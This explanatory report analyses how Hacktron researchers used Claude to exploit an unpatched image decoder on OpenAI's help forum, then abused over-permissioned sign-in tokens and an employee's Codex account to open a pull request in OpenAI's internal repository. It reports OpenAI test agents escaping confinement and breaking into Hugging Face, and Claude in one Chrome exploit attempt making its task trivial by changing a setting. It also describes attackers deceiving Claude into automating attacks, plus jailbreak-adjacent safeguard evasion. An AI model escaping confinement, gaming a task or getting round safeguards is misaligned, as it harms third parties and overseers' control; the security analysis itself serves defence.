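# What Hacktron's Claude-assisted access to OpenAI's code says about AI labs' own security

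## What a frontier lab has to protect and how outsiders reach it

On 25 July 2026, Harsh Jaiswal, Mohan Pedhapati and Rahul Maini of the security firm Hacktron took over the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI staff. Through one of those accounts they reached openai/openai, the company's main internal source code repository. They did part of the technical work with Claude, which OpenAI's rival Anthropic sells to the public. *Hacking OpenAI* (rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob, 2026), which they published in September under their online handles, puts the time from first finding to repository at under 72 hours. They proved their access by proposing one harmless change to the code, and they report that they deliberately avoided learning anything sensitive. The route they describe reached source code but not OpenAI's trained models.

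There is little reason to doubt the core of Hacktron's account, even though the company sells security services and gains from a striking story, because OpenAI fixed its side of the problem within a day and later paid for the report. It is less clear whether the break-in shows that frontier labs in general are vulnerable, as CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* suggested. Frontier labs are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. Judging how vulnerable they are takes some knowledge of what they hold and how people get at it.

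### What a lab holds

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and they are the most expensive thing a lab owns. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who copies the weights avoids that cost, but still needs computers to run the model, which RAND estimated would cost under half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). The thief also needs the model's architecture, meaning its structure before training, which the weights may reveal. The lab can then neither monitor how the thief uses the model nor take it back. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the best models of its day leaked permanently, and cited press reports about models from Meta and the French company Mistral.

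The size of a frontier model's weights, which run to terabytes, helps protect them. At 100 megabits a second, one terabyte takes about 22 hours to leave a network, which gives a watchful security team time to notice. Few employees need to read the whole file, so a lab can also let people use a model without letting them copy it.

Know-how is much less bulky, and some of the most valuable ideas are short enough to leak through an overheard phone call. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), examines the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper, such as new architectures, ways of cleaning training data, methods for improving a model after its main training, and tricks for running it faster. It cites an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight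 months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, stealing two years' worth of secret methods would cut a thief's computing bill by roughly seven-eighths.

Stolen weights give the thief one model, ready to run, while a stolen training method improves every model the thief trains afterwards, provided the thief has the computers, data and engineers to train any. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Anyone who had stolen this method before publication would have gained no working model, but would have had an advantage that carried over from one generation of models to the next. A thief without the resources to use such a method could still sell it to someone who has them.

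Much of this know-how sits in source code, from which an intruder can also learn how a company's systems fit together. The intruder can search the code for further flaws, or for passwords and keys that a programmer left in by mistake.

Labs also hold unreleased plans, which competitors could use to time their own launches. Their customer data is sensitive too, because people tell chatbots about their health, their legal troubles and their employers' business. A thief could sell that material or use it for blackmail or impersonation. Hacktron's route put some of this material within reach by exposing anyone who had logged in to OpenAI's help forum. Bradbury (2026) pointed out in *Researchers used Claude to hack OpenAI* that this potentially meant many accounts, belonging to the public as well as to staff.

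Staff accounts matter because they can give access to other services. Codex, OpenAI's AI coding agent, can work directly on a user's code once the user has set up a connector, a link that lets an AI account act in another service. Connectors exist for GitHub, where developers store and share code, for the workplace chat service Slack, and for email. Whoever controls the AI account inherits its permissions, so an intruder who holds an employee's Codex account can tell Codex what to do on GitHub without breaking into GitHub itself. rootxharsh and colleagues described the range of services they could in theory have reached this way as huge, though the access they demonstrated was to the code.

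Such an account is close to the centre of daily work at OpenAI. In a write-up of a talk by its engineers, OpenAI said that more than 92% of its technical staff use Codex and that Codex reviews every internal pull request (a proposed change to the code). In a report that RAND published five days before the break-in, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues listed coding assistants with broad access to a company's code among the emerging ways for secrets to leak. They described a somewhat different danger, in which an assistant shows an employee material from a project the employee has no clearance for. Hacktron got the same breadth of access from outside by taking over an employee's account.

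### A repository is not the weights

Hacktron attacked forum software and a login system, not a language model, and gained control of accounts. Some of the coverage blurred this distinction. CBS News' *AI security experts say they used Claude to hack ChatGPT* connected the episode with worries that large language models are vulnerable to cyberattacks.

A code repository holds text that people and coding agents write, including the programs that train models. Running those programs on thousands of processors for weeks or months produces the weights, which are far too large to keep alongside ordinary code. RAND urged labs to gather all copies of the weights on a few closely monitored systems and to reduce the number of people with access. Where a lab does this, an engineer may be able to edit the training code but not download the weights. Hacktron's access doesn't establish how well OpenAI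 separates its code from its weights, because the researchers stopped testing once they had their proof.

An intruder with access to the repository could still do harm. When RAND's experts rated methods of attack, they counted one as a success if it brought a thief closer to the weights, even if several more steps remained. Source code can show an intruder which systems store the weights and which programs are allowed to read them. Permission to propose changes is also useful to an intruder, since a malicious change that got past review could run on the lab's own machines.

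### The routes in

RAND listed 38 methods of stealing weights, from exploiting unpatched software and stolen passwords to bribery and armed break-ins. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues adapted the list to the theft of know-how and identified 44 methods, with help from 20 specialists at a workshop in May 2025. The specialists worried most about people, such as employees who reveal information in conversation or at conferences. They also judged several methods feasible even for amateurs, including the use of exposed passwords, wrongly configured systems and compromised software components, because these depend more on the defender's mistakes than on the attacker's skill. Hacktron's chain combined a flawed component with a configuration error. The specialists gave their ratings before the Claude models that Hacktron used existed, so amateurs can probably use more of the methods now.

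Hardly anyone writes a web service from scratch, so outsiders may be able to get in through the software it borrows. OpenAI's help forum runs on Discourse, forum software from another company. Discourse passes certain uploaded pictures to an image converter, which relies on libheif, an open-source library that decodes the HEIF, HEIC and AVIF image formats. Each piece of borrowed software is a dependency of the program that uses it. A flaw in the lowest piece can expose everything built on top of it, and the people who run the service may never have heard of that piece.

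New versions of components can fix this problem, but they often break other programs. Distributors such as Debian, which publishes a widely used version of the Linux operating system, therefore keep older versions in service and copy in only the security fixes, called backports. This works only if somebody recognises that a change in the new version matters for security. Otherwise, the old version stays vulnerable while the corrected code is public, and an attacker can compare the two.

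The worst outcome of such a flaw is remote code execution, which lets an attacker run commands on someone else's server. The attacker can then read and send anything the server's software can. This might not sound serious on a help forum, where most posts are already public.

The forum mattered because it used single sign-on (SSO), which lets a person log in to several services with one account. A visitor who picks "Sign in with OpenAI" on the forum goes to OpenAI's login service, which verifies the visitor's identity and sends proof back to the forum. The forum never receives the password, but this is safe only if whatever it does receive can't be used anywhere else. If a company misconfigures the login service, someone who controls a minor site can gain control of accounts on an important one. Hacktron reported an error of this general kind at OpenAI.

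A pull request proposes a change to a repository, but the change takes effect only after others review and accept it. Opening one was therefore a convenient way for Hacktron to prove that it could reach a repository and act there under an employee's name. A bug bounty programme pays outsiders for reporting security flaws within a stated scope. Researchers who test outside that scope generally have no promise of payment and may not have permission to test. OpenAI's programme explicitly excluded the forum where Hacktron started.

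### Who does the attacking

RAND ranks attackers by resources, from one person with some professional skill, a few days and up to $1,000, to 1,000 experts with years to work and as much as $1 billion. AI makes resources a less reliable guide to what attackers can do, because three people with a strong model may now manage what used to take a larger team longer. It is more useful to compare recent cases by who, or what, does the work.

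A person working without AI finds and exploits flaws by hand, with conventional tools. The theft reported in The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024) happened before AI models were much help with this work.

An AI-assisted attacker is a person who chooses the target and uses an AI model for part of the technical work. Hacktron's researchers fit this description. They had spent months studying AI companies and already suspected that the forum could lead further into OpenAI before they asked Claude to examine anything. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote in *The Defender's Window* that AI makes buried bugs and forgotten permissions easier to find and exploit. OpenAI has a commercial interest in this claim because it sells tools for finding such weaknesses, but the Hacktron case supports it.

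An AI agent can also attack without a person directing each step. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running during a security test escaped their confinement and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. The people who started the test had not told them to attack another company. Scientific American's *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* described a single agent, but Redwood Research, which investigated independently, later counted about 700 that attacked Hugging Face.

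A state service has resources that no private group has. RAND describes a standard operation by a leading state service as roughly 100 specialists working for a year with a budget of up to $10 million, legal cover and the ability to intercept communications. The most capable states can mount more than 100 of these operations a year. Large technology companies have already been targets. The Star recalled Microsoft president Brad Smith's June 2024 testimony about Chinese hackers who used Microsoft's systems to attack US government networks.

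Some attacks fall between AI-assisted and autonomous. Tangermann's *Hackers Told Claude They Were Just Conducting a Test* describes how Chinese hackers used Claude to automate attacks on banks and governments after telling the model that it worked for a legitimate security firm. Anthropic believed this was the first documented large-scale cyberattack "executed without substantial human intervention", but people had started the campaign and lied to Claude about its purpose, so it was not fully autonomous.

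Labs also expose material by accident. The newsletter essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* lists two such accidents at Anthropic in March 2026. A misconfigured content management system made information about an unreleased model, Mythos Preview, public earlier than the company had intended, and later that month the company mistakenly exposed the source code of its coding tool, Claude Code. A third incident, in April, was part accident and part intrusion. An unauthorised group reached Mythos Preview itself on the day its limited release began, through access Anthropic had given to an outside contractor. The group could then use the model, which is still far short of having its weights.

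## From a forum image upload to OpenAI's internal repository

Hacktron chose OpenAI's help forum because it accepts "Sign in with OpenAI". The researchers suspected that anyone who controlled the forum's server could get into accounts on OpenAI's other services. To test this, they first had to run commands on the server.

rootxharsh and colleagues set out their route as nine links: the libheif decoder, the Debian package that supplied it, the image converter ImageMagick, Discourse, the forum itself, OpenAI's sign-in system, ChatGPT and Codex accounts, the GitHub connection, and the internal repository. Other organisations maintained the software in the first four links. OpenAI decided to attach its own logins to the forum, and it was responsible for nearly everything after that.

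### Three days in July

The work began on Thursday 23 July 2026. Hacktron's timeline gives hours only for the decisive day, a Saturday.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 23 July | Hacktron examines how Discourse handles uploaded images and finds that its copy of libheif lacks security fixes |
| 24 July | A first version of the attack works only with a standard memory protection switched off |
| 25 July, 05:00–06:00 | Hacktron gains remote code execution and administrator access on the forum |
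| 25 July, 08:00–10:00 | Hacktron sends its first report to OpenAI |
| 25 July, 13:30–15:30 | Hacktron enters employee accounts, opens the pull request, adds this to its report and stops testing |
| 25 July, 22:49 | OpenAI confirms that it has fixed its side |
| 26 July | Discourse answers a separate report that Hacktron sent on 25 July |
| 27 July | Discourse has a fix ready |
| 28 July | Discourse publishes a security advisory |

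The timeline supports Hacktron's claim of "less than 72 hours". CBS News places the firm in India, and even if the researchers started at midnight Indian time on 23 July, they stopped testing 69 hours later. They got from the forum to the repository in at most ten and a half hours, including the time they spent writing the report.

The researchers entered the employee accounts after sending that first report. OpenAI's confirmation came roughly 14 hours after the submission, which puts the submission at about 09:00 and the work on employee accounts at least four and a half hours later. Hacktron said it did this to demonstrate the practical impact. This reason has some merit, because a company can easily underrate a report about a help forum, especially at a weekend. The researchers also messaged friends at OpenAI directly. But they had already confirmed before the first report that the problem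 reached beyond the forum, so entering staff accounts only added evidence of how serious the flaw was.

OpenAI's bounty programme excluded the forum, so the Chinese business outlet Yicai (第一财经) was too generous in calling the whole exercise authorised testing in its report *三人团队、一个Claude，攻破OpenAI内部代码库* (2026).

### The decoder and the missing fix

iPhones save photographs in the HEIC format by default, and libheif turns such files into pixels that other programs can use. Its developers wrote it in C and C++, languages that leave much of the handling of memory to the programmer. If the programmer makes a mistake, a specially made picture can cause the decoder to read or write outside the memory reserved for it. In mild cases the program crashes or leaks a little data. In the worst case the attacker gets to run commands, and this is what Hacktron achieved.

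According to rootxharsh and colleagues, libheif's maintainers had already corrected the code in 2025 but did not document the change as a security fix. With a clear label, the ordinary safeguard, Debian would have known that the change needed a backport.

The official records give a later date. In *Von der Backport-Lücke zum OpenAI-Konto*, Cornelißen (2026) compared Hacktron's post with the published advisories and identified the flaw as CVE-2026-32882 (CVE numbers are public identifiers for security flaws). The US government's National Vulnerability Database published its entry, *CVE-2026-32882 Detail* (NVD, 2026), on 19 May 2026. The entry lists every version up to 1.21.2 as vulnerable and version 1.22.0 as fixed.

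Both dates can be right, since the maintainers may have changed the code in 2025 and announced its importance for security only in May 2026. The later date is the one that matters for server administrators, because those who followed security notices had no reason to act before then. Even so, the notice had been public for 65 days when Hacktron began work.

Debian was responsible for the next weakness, an unpatched libheif flaw that a backport would have fixed. Debian released its fix on 8 August, two weeks after the break-in, in an update that Cornelißen says also fixed eleven other libheif flaws. Debian's *CVE-2026-32882* lists the package as fixed in Debian 13 but still vulnerable in Debian 12.

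It is uncertain which libheif package the forum used. Trent (2026), in *Claude Didn't Hack OpenAI. OpenAI's OpSec Did*, says the forum ran libheif 1.19.7 on Debian 12, and Cornelißen also gives 1.19.7 as Debian 12's version, but Debian's own record lists 1.15.1. Perhaps Discourse took libheif from another package source, or perhaps both writers have the number wrong. The forum was exposed either way, because both versions are older than the fixed one. But if it did run on Debian 12, waiting for Debian's August update would not have helped.

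#### How severe the flaw was

The correct severity score for CVE-2026-32882 itself is 7.1 out of 10 on the industry's standard scale, though some published accounts of the flaw give 8.8. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-32882* (2026) lists 7.1, and Intruder's *CVE-2026-32882* (2026) attributes that score to GitHub, where the libheif project publishes its advisories. The National Vulnerability Database has not added its own score.

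The 8.8 figure comes from Trent, who reported it as Discourse's rating of the problem in its own product. It measures something different from Red Hat's 7.1, which assumes that an attacker can crash the program and read a little of its memory but cannot alter anything. Hacktron ran commands on the server, which is far worse. The standard formula gives 8.8 to a flaw that lets any logged-in user take full control of a server over the internet, and that is close to what happened. Hacktron's *HEIF Heist*, the website for its wider investigation, lists the Discourse attack as requiring a login, which is a weak barrier on a public forum.

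The database describes the flaw as an over-read, in which the decoder reads memory it should not, and OSV's *USN-8454-1*, a security notice for Ubuntu Linux, likewise lists only crashes and leaked information as possible results. But rootxharsh and colleagues wrote that they could both read and write, and they mentioned more than one missing security fix. Version 1.22.0 of libheif fixed at least one neighbouring flaw that does allow writing, which BellSoft's *CVE-2026-32740* (2026) also scores at 8.8. So the attack may have relied on more than the one flaw that most accounts name, or the official entry may understate what that flaw allows. If the entry does understate it, administrators who ranked their updates by severity would have ranked this one too low.

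### From the picture to the forum's server

ImageMagick, the third link, converts pictures between many formats and uses libheif to decode HEIC files. Nothing in Hacktron's account suggests a fault in ImageMagick itself, but it passed an outsider's file to the vulnerable decoder. Cornelißen points out that operators can use ImageMagick's security policy to restrict the formats it accepts. If Discourse had used that policy to refuse HEIC, the attack would have failed at this point, though the restriction would have caused some annoyance to people posting photographs from their phones.

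Discourse normally checks uploads with a smaller tool, FastImage, but FastImage cannot read HEIC, so Discourse passed those files to ImageMagick. The researchers had looked at Discourse before and considered the application itself a hard target, so they targeted one of its dependencies.

Discourse's developers could easily have overlooked the danger. As Cornelißen explains, libheif is not in the list of components that Discourse keeps for its own code. It came with ImageMagick and the underlying Debian system, so an automatic check of Discourse's list would have missed it. Cornelißen recommends rebuilding such systems regularly to get fixes for the underlying software. This is sensible in general, but it would not have protected the forum, because Debian had no fix available on 25 July.

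A sandbox would have worked regardless of Debian's schedule. The image converter would have run in a closed-off process that could read one picture, write another and reach nothing else on the server, so an attacker who took it over would have controlled very little. Hacktron expects more flaws of this kind in the decoders, and recommends short-lived sandboxes or switching off the decoding of these formats where a service doesn't need it. Without a sandbox, the researchers went from an uploaded picture to administrator access on the forum, the fifth link in the chain.

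Discourse hosted the forum's server for OpenAI and looked after the software, while OpenAI decided who could log in and how. Attacks on image decoders tend to crash them repeatedly before they succeed, and Cornelißen advises operators to watch for bursts of crashes. An alert might have given someone time to disconnect the forum from OpenAI's logins, though it would not have prevented the break-in. Hacktron knows of only one company, Shopify, that noticed anything during Hacktron's wider investigation.

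Discourse responded quickly. It replied on the Sunday and had a fix on the Monday, twelve days ahead of Debian. It also added a sandbox for image processing as a second line of defence. 第一财经 reported that Discourse fixed the flaw on the day it heard of it, but Hacktron's timeline is more specific and probably right. OffSeq's *AI-Built Exploit and Sign-In Flaw Opened Path to Internal OpenAI Code* (2026), an automated summary of a report by the trade publication SecurityWeek, also gives two days for the fix.

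Discourse patched the forums it hosts. Organisations that host Discourse themselves had to rebuild their installations, because the usual update through the web interface could leave the old libheif in place. OpenAI's forum seems to have been offline for part of that weekend, judging by a topic there dated 27 July and titled "The OpenAI Developer Community Forum is back!"

### The sign-in flaw

If OpenAI had set up its sign-in system properly, the attack would have ended at the forum. Hacktron could have read whatever the forum stored and posted under its administrators' names, but it could not have reached the company's code.

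A login service issues a token, a string of characters that serves as proof of identity. A token can also carry permissions, which anyone who holds it can use. A forum needs very few permissions, just enough to identify the member and perhaps get their email address.

OffSeq describes OpenAI's tokens as having excessive permissions for the company's programming interfaces, which software uses to make requests to a service. 第一财经 reported that Hacktron obtained users' tokens after breaking into the forum's server, that some worked beyond the forum, and that some belonged to OpenAI employees. Hacktron used these excessive permissions to take over ChatGPT and Codex accounts.

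According to Hacktron, anyone who logged in to the forum could have lost control of their ChatGPT and Codex accounts in this way. Plumb (2026) wrote in *Monorepos make coding agents more useful* that the takeover worked "without further interaction" from people who had already logged in. A strong password probably would not have protected them, because an attacker with a valid token does not need to log in.

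This makes the sign-in flaw the most serious of the flaws Hacktron used. The libheif flaw gave Hacktron control of one server. The sign-in flaw let it use that server to get into the accounts of everyone who had used it, including people with access to OpenAI's code. Cornelißen and Trent both relay Hacktron's statement that this wasn't specific to Discourse, and that any service using OpenAI's sign-in would have led to the same result once an attacker controlled it. If that is right, a prompt fix from Debian would have blocked this route but left the same attack possible through other services.

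Hacktron demonstrated the attack through the forum, however, so the claim about other services is an inference. According to 第一财经, OpenAI said it had narrowed the permissions of the forum's login tokens and revoked the affected tokens and sessions. That description doesn't establish whether tokens OpenAI issued to other sites also had excessive permissions.

Responsibility is clearer, since OpenAI ran the sign-in system and could fix it on its own. The safeguard, which OpenAI applied afterwards, was to give the forum tokens that work only on the forum. Trent argues that a company should go further and separate the identities people use on community sites from those that give access to its production systems. This seems right for employees, since an engineer does not need to use the account that can reach the company's code to answer questions on a public forum.

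Trent treats the break-in as mainly a failure of OpenAI's own security practice, and is right that OpenAI's flaw did more than the forum's to make the repository accessible. But Trent plays down the forum half of the chain as a crashed image process, when it gave full control of a server that thousands of people trust with their logins.

### From an employee's account to the code

At least one of the employee ChatGPT accounts had Codex connected to OpenAI's organisation on GitHub. Even an account with nothing connected to it would have given Hacktron an employee's conversations, which might have been damaging on its own.

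Codex works in a temporary, isolated environment. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI Codex vulnerability enabled GitHub token theft via command injection, report finds* (2026), an article about a different flaw, explains that Codex copies the repository into this environment and authenticates to GitHub with a short-lived token. Short-lived tokens protect well against token theft but much less against someone who controls the account, because that person can start another task and Codex will obtain a new token.

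At this seventh link, OpenAI was responsible for what a staff account could do. It could have required a fresh login, for instance with a physical security key, before giving a new session access to company code. A stolen session would then have allowed little beyond chatting with ChatGPT, but engineers who use Codex all day would have had to log in more often.

The eighth link, the connection to GitHub, depended on the permissions OpenAI had granted. The usual rule, least privilege, is to give an account or program only the access its task requires. Erik Avakian, a former chief information security officer for the state of Pennsylvania, told Plumb that an agent that only needs to read code should not be able to change it. GitHub lets an organisation limit a connected application to chosen repositories and set what it may do in each. With read-only access, Hacktron could still have read the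 code, but it could not have opened its pull request through Codex.

OpenAI keeps much of its code in a single large repository, or monorepo, which makes it harder to restrict who can read which parts. As Plumb explains, GitHub's permissions apply to a whole repository, so an application that can read one directory of a monorepo can read all of them. An organisation can require the people responsible for a piece of code to approve any change to it, and can require automatic tests before the change takes effect. These controls are sound protections against sabotage, but they do not restrict reading.

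A frontier lab has at least as much reason to fear that intruders will read its code as that they will sabotage it, because much of its advantage lies in methods a competitor could copy. For most other companies, sabotage may be the greater worry. People familiar with OpenAI's systems told 第一财经 that the monorepo holds a large amount of code related to the company's algorithms but no model weights.

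Avakian says that code which needs different levels of protection may not belong in the same repository. Splitting up the repository would have limited what Hacktron could reach at the ninth link, but it would also have made Codex less useful, because the agent works best when it can see how the parts of a system fit together. OpenAI would have to decide which of its methods are sensitive enough to justify the inconvenience.

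### What Hacktron showed and what it inferred

The firmest evidence for the last step is pull request 1186742 in openai/openai. According to Trent, it proposed a change to a README, a text file that describes a project. At OpenAI's request, Hacktron removed the link to the pull request from its post. The pull request was a good choice of proof because OpenAI could look it up in its own records and the researchers did not need to copy anything. It does not show that they could have altered the code OpenAI runs, which would have required getting a change accepted.

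Reports differ on how many employees were affected. Сизов (2026), in *Дослідники використали Claude з Anthropic для злому OpenAI*, wrote of several accounts, while Plumb described the takeover of one account connected to GitHub. The two reports are compatible, because Hacktron says it compromised the ChatGPT accounts of "multiple" employees and used one employee's Codex to open the pull request that served as proof. Hacktron has not said how many accounts it compromised.

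A more awkward difference concerns what the researchers read. Plumb wrote that they stopped short of reading OpenAI's source code. OpenAI's own review found limited reading of private repositories, according to OffSeq and 第一财经. OffSeq mentions metadata (information about the repositories rather than their contents) and commits (recorded changes to code), while 第一财经 also mentions code.

Much of this may depend on whether the researchers or Codex read the code. Codex cannot propose a change to a file without opening the repository that contains it, so OpenAI's logs would show some access even if the researchers looked at nothing themselves. OpenAI is better placed than Hacktron to know what left its systems, but it also has a reason to downplay the episode. Since the two companies agree that nobody copied the code in bulk, "limited access" is a safer description than "no access".

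Hacktron's larger claims concern what it could have done. Its *HEIF Heist* site puts a "dump of OpenAI private repositories" first in a list of things the image flaw "could have allowed". The heading is accurate, but a hurried reader could mistake the list for a record of thefts. The inference is reasonable, because Codex already copies a repository to work on it, and an intruder could have asked it for one file after another. Hacktron stopped, so it is unknown whether OpenAI would have noticed and cut off the access before much code was taken.

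Access to Slack and email is more speculative. It would have depended on which services the affected employees had connected to their accounts, and Hacktron described only what it could "theoretically" have reached. OffSeq reports no confirmed access to Slack messages. The same *HEIF Heist* list mentions an attack on Slack, but that attack went through Slack's own image handling and did not involve OpenAI's employees.

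## What Claude did and what the researchers did

Hacktron's researchers did the parts of the break-in that required knowing OpenAI, and Claude did most of the work on the image decoder, libheif. The researchers had chosen the company, the forum and the image-upload route before they brought Claude in. On 23 July, rootxharsh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 a copy of the forum's software and asked it to look for security problems in the installed version of libheif.

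Claude found that the package lacked some security fixes. Trent, who wants to put Claude's role in proportion, understates it by starting with the later work of writing the attack. A person could easily have missed the unlabelled change in libheif among thousands of others. Pedhapati had warned in April, in Hacktron's *I Let Claude Opus Write a Chrome Exploit* (2026), that developers could once hide a security fix among ordinary changes, but models read all of them. Still, the discovery may have taken less insight than it seems, because a notice about the flaw had been public since May.

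An attacker who knows that a server is missing a fix still needs an exploit, a file or program that uses the flaw to take control of the server. *ExploitGym*, a paper on how well AI agents write exploits, explains that writing one is hard even for experts because modern software has several layers of protection, and an attacker usually has to combine a series of partial gains to get past them all. Claude refused to attack live systems but still wrote the exploit for the forum, and the researchers built the setup in which it could test its attempts.

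After the forum, the researchers took over again. Trent credits them with finding the sign-in flaw, and they decided what to leave unread and when to stop and report. The AI that worked inside OpenAI's repository was OpenAI's own Codex, which opened the pull request on the researchers' instructions.

### Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 on the same problem

Opus 4.8 wrote an exploit that worked with a standard memory protection switched off, but over several sessions it could not produce one that worked reliably against Discourse's normal configuration. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on 24 July (Willison, 2026). According to Trent, Hacktron gave Opus 5 the same problem in a new session that evening and had a first working exploit in about three hours. It was for a different type of processor from the one Discourse uses, so the team still had to adapt it, and by the next morning they controlled the forum.

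This comparison is unusually clean for real work, because the problem and the people stayed the same and Anthropic, not Hacktron, decided when the new model arrived. Collins (2026), in *White hat hackers breach OpenAI using Anthropic's Claude in under 72 hours*, wrote that the release of Opus 5 "changed everything".

This is still only one success, and the same model can fail at a task in one session and succeed in another. Suppose "several sessions" means four. If the two models were equally good and the sessions were independent, the chance of four failures and then a success would be at most about 8%. Luck alone is therefore an unlikely explanation, but a possible one, especially since people tend to publish the runs that make a good story.

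A more serious problem is that the researchers had learned a lot in between. By the evening of 24 July they knew where the flaw was, had a test copy of the forum to work on, and had seen which approaches failed. A new session has no memory of earlier ones, but the researchers could include what they had learned in its instructions. Opus 4.8 might also have done better with a fresh start and better instructions. A fair test would have given both models the same notes and run each of them several times. Hacktron was trying to get into a server rather than compare models, so it moved on once something worked.

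Even if the new model made all the difference, it may have been only modestly more reliable at each step. One bad step can ruin an exploit, so a modest improvement per step can look like a breakthrough to the person using the model. In a hypothetical ten-step exploit, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time will succeed about 11% of the time, while one that gets each step right 95% of the time will succeed about 60% of the time.

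Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* describes the kind of improvement that would have this effect, calling the model "much stronger at verifying its work and iterating carefully until it succeeds". This is Anthropic's description of a product it sells, and it is about the model in general, not the break-in. It does fit exploit writing, which has many intermediate stages at which a model can check whether it is on the right track.

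Wider evidence also suggests that models have improved at this work in jumps. Epoch AI, the research organisation that published *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face*, built an index of models' ability to write exploits for realistic systems. Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored far above the earlier trend on that index. Hacktron used a different model in July, but the result makes a sudden gain from one release to the next more plausible.

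Jaiswal's *Breaking into PostHog* describes an earlier handover between Claude models, during an attack on PostHog, whose analytics software Hacktron used. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote an exploit that worked in the laboratory but could not get it to work on the company's live system. Anthropic released Opus 4.8 during this work, and Jaiswal switched to it and succeeded, with "plenty of back-and-forth". As a comparison of the two models, this handover has the same weakness as the one in July, because Opus 4.8 started from a nearly finished exploit.

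A real difference between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 is therefore the most likely explanation for what happened on 24 July. The evidence doesn't show how large the difference was or whether it would appear on another task.

### The Chrome exploit of April 2026

Three months before the OpenAI break-in, Pedhapati, Hacktron's chief technology officer, asked Claude to build an attack on V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the programs in web pages, and recorded how much help Claude needed. The target was the copy of Chrome inside the chat application Discord, which was nine major versions behind, and Claude was to use flaws that were already public. As with libheif, the danger came from the delay between a flaw being fixed and the fix reaching the software people use.

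The work took a week. Claude, almost entirely Opus 4.6, used about 2.3 billion tokens over 1,765 requests, at a cost of $2,283. It tried 27 approaches that failed over 22 sessions. The finished exploit opened the calculator on Pedhapati's own computer, a standard, harmless way to show that an exploit works. An attacker would have needed another flaw, in Discord's website, to use it against Discord's users.

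Pedhapati also spent about 20 hours guiding the model, and described this work as purely operational: ending unproductive sessions and nudging Claude towards better targets. That description seems too modest. After many wasted sessions, Pedhapati stopped letting Claude choose the target and picked the flaw that Claude eventually used, which Claude had not recognised as the easier one. When Claude got stuck on something unfamiliar, Pedhapati had to study the subject before guiding it further. A beginner would not have known which sessions to end. VPNCentral's *Researcher says Claude Opus helped build a working Chrome exploit chain* compared the model to a highly capable but unreliable assistant, which is about right.

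In the write-up, Pedhapati complains that Claude guessed at facts it could have checked, forgot what it had already tried, and rarely recovered on its own once stuck. At one point it made the task trivial by changing a setting, then completed the easier version. It also needed an elaborate test setup, which Pedhapati called one of the hardest parts of the experiment.

About three months later, Pedhapati reported in *Watching GPT-5.6 Write a Chrome Exploit* on a similar attempt with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra against a much newer version of Chrome. The model finished in three days with "limited nudges", and most of the problems reported in April did not recur. It used 74 sub-agents, copies of the model that each took on part of the problem, and they did roughly 70% of the work.

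| Hacktron's target | Model | Result | Time, cost and human help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old Chrome inside Discord, April | Claude Opus 4.6 | Working exploit | One week, about 20 hours of guidance, $2,283 |
| PostHog's live system | Claude Opus 4.6, then 4.8 | 4.6 succeeded in the laboratory, 4.8 on the live system | About 36 hours, much back-and-forth |
| Recent Chrome, about three months after April | GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra | Working exploit | Three days, limited nudges, $1,597 |
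| Discourse's image handling, July | Claude Opus 4.8, then Opus 5 | 4.8 partly succeeded, Opus 5 fully | Several failed sessions, then about three hours to a first version |

Between the two Chrome attempts, token use fell by only a tenth and the cost by less than a third. Expert time, which had been the scarcer resource, fell much more. Pedhapati valued the 20 hours of it used in April at about $4,000, more than the bill for the AI.

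The table can't be used to measure the pace of progress because the tasks differ so much. Chrome is among the most heavily defended programs in common use, while libheif is an image library that few of its users think about. Pedhapati also gave GPT-5.6 clearly defined stages to work through.

A single model's results also vary a lot between tasks. In Jaiswal's later comparison of models on the PostHog exploit, Grok 4.5, from Elon Musk's company xAI, was the fastest to complete the whole chain, taking under two hours without a hint. In Pedhapati's Chrome test, the same model made no progress for so long that Pedhapati stopped it. Anyone who had seen only one of these tests would have badly misjudged Grok 4.5, which is a good reason not to conclude too much from one night with Opus 5.

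### Who else could have done it

Matt Fredrikson, chief executive of the AI security company Gray Swan, told TechCrunch that anyone could use these tools for $200 a month and break into a company like OpenAI, according to a Ukrainian-language report by Сизов. His claim about the price is reasonable, since Hacktron spent under $3,000 on tokens for its whole investigation of image flaws at many companies.

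The word "anyone" is harder to defend, because both researchers were experienced. Jaiswal, who led the work on OpenAI, has hunted for security flaws since 2016 and earned $115,000 from Meta and $50,000 from Apple for two of them. Pedhapati had taken control of programs such as Discord and VS Code, and had found critical flaws in ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser. They knew which small service was worth attacking and could tell when a model's work was unproductive. In April Pedhapati expected stronger models to help a small, capable team far more than a random amateur, and the July report still concluded that "the judgment stays human".

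Hacktron may also have had access to a special version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic offered only to qualified security professionals, according to 凤凰网's *外媒曝：黑客用Anthropic的Claude入侵了OpenAI* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Wall Street Journal's story. When Anthropic released Opus 4.7 in April, it had already added safeguards that block high-risk security requests and invited legitimate professionals to apply for verified access, VPNCentral reported. By June, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), both companies were selling their strongest security abilities only to selected customers. The public version of Claude Fable 5 passed some risky security requests to Opus 4.8, which suggests that Anthropic considered Opus 4.8 the safer model to answer them.

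If the Journal is right that Hacktron was using a version of Opus 4.8 meant for security work, the model's ordinary safeguards can't explain its failure. It is less clear what kind of access the team had to Opus 5 on its first evening. If they used the version on general sale, any customer with their skills could have had the same help. If they had special access again, the case is weaker evidence of what an unvetted attacker could do.

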